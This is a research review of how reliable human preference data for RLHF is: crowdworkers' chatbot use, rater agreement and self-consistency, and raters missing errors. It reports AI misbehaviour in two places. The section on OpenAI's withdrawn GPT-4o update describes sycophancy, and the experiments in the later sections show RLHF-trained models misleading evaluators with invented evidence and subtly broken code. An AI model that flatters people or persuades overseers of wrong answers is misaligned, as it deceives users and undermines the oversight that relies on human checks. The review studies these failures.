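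In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short paid tasks online, had used a language model for between 33% and 46% of their summaries. The workers earned $1 for summarizing a medical abstract. The researchers trained a detector on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new ones from the workers. It flagged 21 as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 with at least 98% confidence. The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

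The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and a larger group of colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform used mostly for research, and again estimated that about a third of summaries were machine-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a second experiment with 720 workers, the rate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the team asked workers directly not to use a chatbot and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers whether they had used a chatbot was not a reliable test, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest checks admitted it.

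By 2025 the choice of platform seemed to make a large difference. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones to about 50 people on each platform. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for suspected chatbot use, mainly by recording who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, but they could not confirm that these people had used a chatbot. About two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

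The newest and by far the largest measurement, from October 2026, is much more reassuring about Prolific. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked workers to donate their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records, and 408 did. They matched the two by time instead of guessing from the style of the text. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over the period, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once.

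The top 5% of workers, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only about one in 18 of their submissions. The overall rate of chatbot use could be higher than measured, since three quarters of the workers also used other services whose histories the researchers did not see. But it could be lower for Prolific as a whole, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

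At a rate of 1%, a set of 100,000 comparisons would contain 1,000 assisted labels. However, none of these studies observed people doing RLHF work, and there are reasons to expect a different rate there. Raters may do similar tasks for hours a day, which could make a chatbot more tempting. But some work under surveillance. Mercor, for example, required Katya to install monitoring software before she could start.

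Chatbot use also depends on the form of the task. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a rater in a hurry can save time without a chatbot by clicking at random. Xu and Malkin found signs of this. Of the people they suspected of using a chatbot, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though the leading chatbots get it right. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. However, Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions included answers from a fixed set, such as choices or ratings, so raters do use chatbots for this kind of work.

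Raters who use AI have little financial reason to stop. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had explicitly forbidden AI. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text, so it would miss a rater who had a chatbot choose between two answers. The chatbot's choice may be right, but the buyer has paid a person's wage for something a language model could have supplied directly for much less.

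### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies with a popular product can collect ratings from their users instead of paying raters. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, which can give OpenAI more labels than any vendor could supply. In April 2025 OpenAI used this feedback in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days.

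OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that the company began releasing on 24 April and finished releasing the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

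OpenAI says that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it "likely" made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

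A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the clicks 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.90 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so training now rewards flattery even though each signal's scores are unchanged. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

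A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries less information than a paid comparison. It rates one answer without an alternative, and it comes only from users who choose to click. The user who clicks is always the one who wrote the prompt, so any flattery in the answer is aimed at the person rating it. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, about whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.

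These clicks were not necessarily rater errors. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer and clicks thumbs-up has reported their reaction correctly. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, more careful clicking would not have prevented the problem, because the clicks did not record what OpenAI wanted to know.

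The two statements don't prove that thumbs data caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and in its fuller account OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it and measure sycophancy in both versions. Neither statement includes this comparison. Other researchers' experiments on flattery and persuasion make the explanation plausible, but they can't show what happened in this training run.

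The account is stronger on why the company's tests missed the problem, because OpenAI is describing its own decisions there. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

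The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattering people would tend to do well in both training and the trial. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a launch over behavioural problems, even when user trials looked good.

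## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so a developer usually can't check a rater's choice directly. Instead, the developer can give the same pair of answers to two raters, or to one rater twice, and count how often the choices match. Many claims about rater error are based on these counts.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

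Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, each of which sets a sympathetic answer against a blunt one.

| | Second rater: sympathetic | Second rater: blunt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: sympathetic | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First rater: blunt | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The raters made the same choice on 60 + 13 = 73 pairs, so their raw agreement is 73%. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither had read the answers. Two people clicking at random, but at the same overall rates as these raters, would both pick the sympathetic answer on 54% of pairs (0.75 × 0.72) and both pick the blunt one on 7% (0.25 × 0.28). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how far the raters got from this 61% towards perfect agreement:

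kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every item gets the same verdict. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but two people accepting pairs at random at those rates would agree just as often, so kappa was 0.

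Kappa also depends on how the researcher codes the choices. If the interface shuffles which answer appears on the left and the researcher codes each choice as "left" or "right", each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. Coding the same choices in the table this way would raise kappa from 0.31 to 0.46. When chance agreement is 50%, kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one.

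For datasets with graded scales, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

### What developers have reported

The 63% to 77% agreement range that Casper and colleagues took from early RLHF projects mixes several kinds of comparison. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs of summaries, and raters agreed with researchers on 77%. These figures exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs.

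*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired to test whether people outside the training team liked the model's output, agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening did not obviously produce more agreement.

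Anthropic's figure of about 63% measures agreement between crowdworkers and the company's researchers. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls this agreement poor. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the 77% agreement between raters and researchers judging summaries, a much narrower task. Some of the disagreement at Anthropic may also have been deliberate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's team as letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", so a crowdworker could understand "helpful" differently from a researcher without breaking any instruction.

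Agreement rates in more recent work are not far above this range, even with expert raters. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80% between people who independently judged pairs of legal answers with a rubric. That check covered 5% of 1,331 pairs, or about 67.

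Allowing ties makes a large difference to how often raters agree. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one person who agreed less with the rest. The other five reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that can handle more than two raters. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% raw agreement if each answer wins half the time.

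*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, a weighted kappa of 0.890, for NVIDIA's dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. The researchers collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. They calculated kappa after this filtering, which they acknowledge contributed to the high figure.

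Such filtering can produce perfect agreement from judgements that contain no information. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three will choose the same answer, and keeping three that match gives a kappa of 1. HelpSteer3's ratings were not random, but its 0.890 describes the cleaned dataset and can't be compared with InstructGPT's 73%. The earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 before cleaning and 0.706 after steps that included keeping the three most similar judgements.

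### From an agreement rate to an error rate

It is tempting to read 73% agreement as 27% error, but that is too high even if every disagreement is a mistake. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

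| Who was compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: training raters with each other | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT: separate test group with each other | 77.3% | 13% |
| Anthropic: researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 25% |
| *GDPval*: occupational experts with each other | 71% | 18% |
| *LegalRewardBench*: independent judges with each other | about 80% | 11% |

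Anthropic's 25% estimate also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers make mistakes equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%.

Even when every pair has a right answer, the formula can underestimate error. Suppose all raters judge the same half of the pairs correctly and guess on the other half. They agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, or 75% in total. The formula then gives an error rate of about 15%, but the true rate is 25%. Shared mistakes also lower the estimate, because when a confident falsehood fools every rater, they all agree and the formula counts no error.

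If the disagreement comes from taste, the formula is wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose 84% of people prefer a sympathetic reply to the panicking speaker, 16% prefer a blunt one, and nobody ever misclicks. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is 73%. A 16% chance of error would produce the same rate, so an agreement rate can't show whether raters disagree because of error or taste.

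Adding raters doesn't show whether they disagree because of mistakes or because of different preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The error model predicts about 78%, but a majority vote would have the same effect if the raters had made no mistakes and 16% or 17% of people preferred the other summary.

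### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to sort disagreements by cause. It uses two datasets that kept each rater's judgement. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. Before any cleaning, weighted kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. After the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone was undecided or had only a slight preference, the remaining disagreements about the winner made up 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

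Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories of cause from 100 disagreements in each dataset, then three of them classified 50 more from each. A disagreement could have several causes. The most common was a difference in the answers' length, which contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, and mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error.

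The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the categories describe the answers and not what the raters were thinking. None of the ten categories covers careless clicks. Most pairs of answers differ in length or format, so a mistaken click would often look like a preference for the shorter answer. The three researchers also agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for the full set of causes. Their work shows that most disagreements could have a sensible explanation, but it doesn't establish how many do.

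*Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closer to an experiment, because the team changed only the question raters were asked. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Some of the original disagreement therefore probably came from raters weighing helpfulness against safety differently, but some of the improvement may have come from narrower questions being easier to answer correctly.

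Differences in background explain little of the disagreement about harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline cases. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers let the traits interact. These figures are low partly because most of the variation came from differences between prompts, but a developer still could not predict most individual disagreements from a questionnaire about the raters.

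Some questions may also have no single right answer for raters to agree on. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether answers to locally contentious questions were acceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three people judged three answers and could accept more than one. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. For example, one person may reasonably accept 1957 as the year Malaysia became independent, because Malaya did then, and another may accept 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

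The 79% shows that raters often see nothing wrong with the answer that a forced choice would make them reject. Chua and colleagues interpret it as a sign that several coherent points of view exist side by side. But the participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved answer. The percentage is therefore no evidence of coherent viewpoints, and the participants' written reasons are a better source.

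### Asking the same person twice

Asking raters the same question twice can distinguish differences in taste from errors. A rater who firmly prefers blunt answers will disagree with most colleagues but make the same choice a week later. A rater who misclicks or has no settled opinion will also disagree with their own earlier choices.

Suppose raters agree with each other 73% of the time and with their own earlier choices 85% of the time. Random slips in about 8% of judgements would explain the changes in their own answers. A minority preference held by about 9% of people on a typical pair would explain the remaining disagreement between raters. If no rater judged the same pair twice, all the disagreement between raters could be mistaken for a 16% rate of random error.

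Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should run such checks before deciding how to combine raters' choices. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot based on whatever aspect of the question stands out.

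Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. PRISM contains scores that people from 75 countries gave to chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected. Ghafouri's team used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, with identical prompts scoring 1. They set the threshold for a similar pair at 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's scores for it differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

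Neither percentage measures only how often raters contradict themselves. According to the appendix, 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those had identical answers. In the others, the rater was scoring two different answers and may have had a good reason to score them differently. The appendix also gives a rate of 54.9% of 43,933 pairs for PRISM at the same threshold, without explaining how it relates to the 19.9%.

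The PluriHarms figure has a more serious problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other about teenagers. In 106 cases, a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The appendix classifies these ratings as consistent, but they are also among the 240 pairs of ratings counted as inconsistent because the gap exceeds 15 points. The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test. Their scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

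### The 44 exact repeats

In 44 cases in PRISM, a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. One person wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

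Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including the answer about Kanye West, which could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

The authors acknowledge that these labels are their own interpretations. They report that the type of content strongly predicted the label, with all 18 cases of small talk classed as non-attitudes. But they had used the type of content to choose the labels, so this finding is close to circular. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't say how many exact repeats received similar scores. The cases show that some raters contradict themselves badly, but not how often.

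A simpler explanation is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with wording and content. They give no figures for the people who passed the checks. The variation with content doesn't rule out inattention either, because a bored rater would probably take the least care over a greeting. Their argument is more convincing for the reworded harm prompts, where a particular phrase could easily catch a careful reader's eye.

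### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change how a prompt was judged. For each rater in PluriHarms, they measured how much scores varied within a theme such as self-harm, compared with random groups of prompts scored by the same person. They removed the half with the most variation, then repeatedly drew five people from the rest and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that the verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average.

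It isn't clear that this filter removes unreliable people. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to range from harmless to clearly dangerous prompts, so an attentive rater should give varied scores within a theme. A rater who gave every self-harm prompt a 95 would count as more consistent than one who scored a request for prevention advice lower than a request for methods. The first rater would also have a high average, which could explain much of the 13-point gap.

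The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where 17 verdicts flipped when the researchers kept only the consistent half and 11 flipped when they kept only the inconsistent half. If the test covered all 150 prompts, 17 flips would be 11.3% and the two counts together would be 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would flip if they removed half the raters at random, which matters because the dataset has many borderline cases. They also didn't retrain a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

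### Choices instead of scores

Developers could object that this evidence doesn't apply to the data they use. PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores, and the PluriHarms scores are for prompts, not answers. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone doing RLHF trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. A person who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

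*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, offers some support for this objection. Raters agreed more closely when they compared two items than when they scored each one alone. The share of scores at the extremes of the scale, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another.

But choices between answers can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 repeats. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. Because the questions were their own, they had more reason to hold an opinion than a contractor reading a stranger's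 prompt.

With ten people and 75 repeats, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences might be chance. The interface also offered "about the same", so some people may have switched to a tie rather than reversed their preference. Even so, the result is the best available answer to the objection about scores. If it holds more widely, people could disagree with themselves as often as InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other, in which case stable differences in taste would explain little of the disagreement between raters.

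How consistent raters are with themselves also depends on what they are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but people seem to find it easier to judge how similar two answers are than to decide which they prefer.

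A developer can respond by discarding weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this for both training and testing, leaving 291 of the 673 comparisons that had a winner, which more than doubled the cost of each usable comparison.

Measuring the problem is much cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who clicks at random but not to rank competent raters. A person whose true self-agreement is 85% could easily score from 70% to 100% on 20 repeats. Pooling the repeats across a whole team, though, would give the developer a reliable estimate of how much of the disagreement between raters reflects individual raters' inconsistency.

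## Experiments that test whether raters notice errors

Hidden repeats can reveal that a rater is inconsistent, but not that they make the same mistake every time. To detect consistent mistakes, researchers need to know the right answer without relying on the rater. Some plant an error and count how many raters find it. Others use questions with an answer key, or ask more careful judges to review the same answers. Planted errors may be unusually hard to spot, and careful judges make mistakes too, but these methods still measure error more directly than an agreement rate does.

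### Confident answers and factual mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested what raters overlook when they give an answer a single score. They hired native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific and showed them 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were references from existing datasets. One group of raters checked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, claims to abilities that a chatbot lacks, repetition, needless refusal, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, distortion of information in the prompt, and self-contradiction. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked.

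The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and distortions of the prompt lowered it much less, so training a model on such scores would only weakly penalize factual errors. Four types had no measurable effect, but they appeared in under 1% of texts, too few to show whether raters care about them.

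To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one answer in a pair with an answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the replacement below the other answer more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked replacements as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Raters apparently became more likely to find other faults in an answer once they disliked it.

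A second experiment varied the tone of the answers. The models received an instruction, hidden from raters, to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Two other instructions made the language simpler or more complex. Since a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the three authors checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

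| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors. The authors found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported them less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave the models fewer chances to be wrong.

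The researchers were not ideal judges, because they knew what they were testing and could recognise an assertive answer by its tone. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Their percentages also correspond to only about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the difference between those two rates could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the way the researchers combined the raters' judgements. In the first experiment they took the most common verdict from four raters. If they did the same here, three raters who missed an error would have outvoted the one who found it.

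Raters also worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven types of error and were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The results therefore apply to people working at that speed and may not hold for people given much more time.

A third group rated how assertive each answer sounded. These ratings correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This doesn't show that sounding confident raises scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. The hidden instructions provide better evidence. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers written without an instruction. But the cautious instruction also told the model to act as if it didn't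 know the topic, and it raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Either change could have lowered the scores by itself.

### Planted flaws in summaries and code

Raters sometimes miss errors even when they aren't rushed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI gave raters a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list every flaw they could find, with no time limit. The researchers told raters to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

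The clearest test in this experiment used summaries that people had written to be misleading, although Casper and colleagues cite the experiment for its results on model-written summaries. Each writer hid a flaw and later checked whether other raters had found it. The raters found the flaw only 27% of the time. They may have skimmed, because the instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

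Code reviewers also did poorly, although they took far longer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

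Ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and so did CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to criticise code. If anything, the test was unfair to the models, because the contractors who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a model would sometimes miss. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software library involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

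The models had a smaller advantage over people on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of these cases, compared with more than 80% for planted bugs. A rater had already spotted each of the natural bugs, so this sample leaves out the mistakes that people tend to miss.

The same team also looked for missed errors in ChatGPT's real training data. They had CriticGPT review answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

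The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it doesn't show that the critic revealed four times as many errors. If CriticGPT flagged half of all answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of the total. Some contractors may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found missed errors at a similar rate in another dataset. It re-examined 500 summaries that human annotators had judged consistent with the source text. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers checked each suggestion themselves. They found factual inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, or 26%, though they couldn't always decide whether a suggestion was really an error.

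### Wrong answers before and after training

Raters may also get worse at spotting errors as the model learns what they approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF, without telling them which version they were seeing.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 experienced readers on the freelance site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The readers earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers used 250 questions with known answers from each task. The second and third columns below cover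 only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF | All rater errors before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, with a reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

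Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. People put in no less effort when checking the trained models: readers still used the full three minutes, and the student programmers spent slightly longer on the code. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the students tried. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt was more readable and passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test a student wrote.

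The reading task was very demanding. Even before training, the error rate was 42.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words. Finishing one in three minutes would require reading more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the usual speed. Most evaluators must have skimmed the passage or relied on the model's argument.

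*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* also raises a serious objection to the training half of the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have answered 86% to 88% of the reading questions from them. The reward models never saw the passage. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, the software had also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

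Chandna's team repeated the training for one of the two reading setups, using the full passages and a newer model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had deliberately limited the information because human judges often work without the full text. The paper doesn't mention this choice.

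Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and their objection doesn't affect its most basic result. The human evaluators had the whole passage and still approved between 30% and 70% of the wrong answers they saw. The objection does cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers so much more convincing. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers, and those models misled people far less often.

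### Flattery and length

Raters can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, one with imagined conversations and one with live ones. In both, participants rated a flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less flattering model's, and were 13% more inclined to use the flattering model again.

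Newer experiments suggest that this preference has a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to agree and validate, one mildly and the other strongly.

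Participants rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. But in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time and the uninstructed one 59.6%. The strongly agreeable version was right only 8.7% of the time, but people rated it about as highly as the uninstructed one. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

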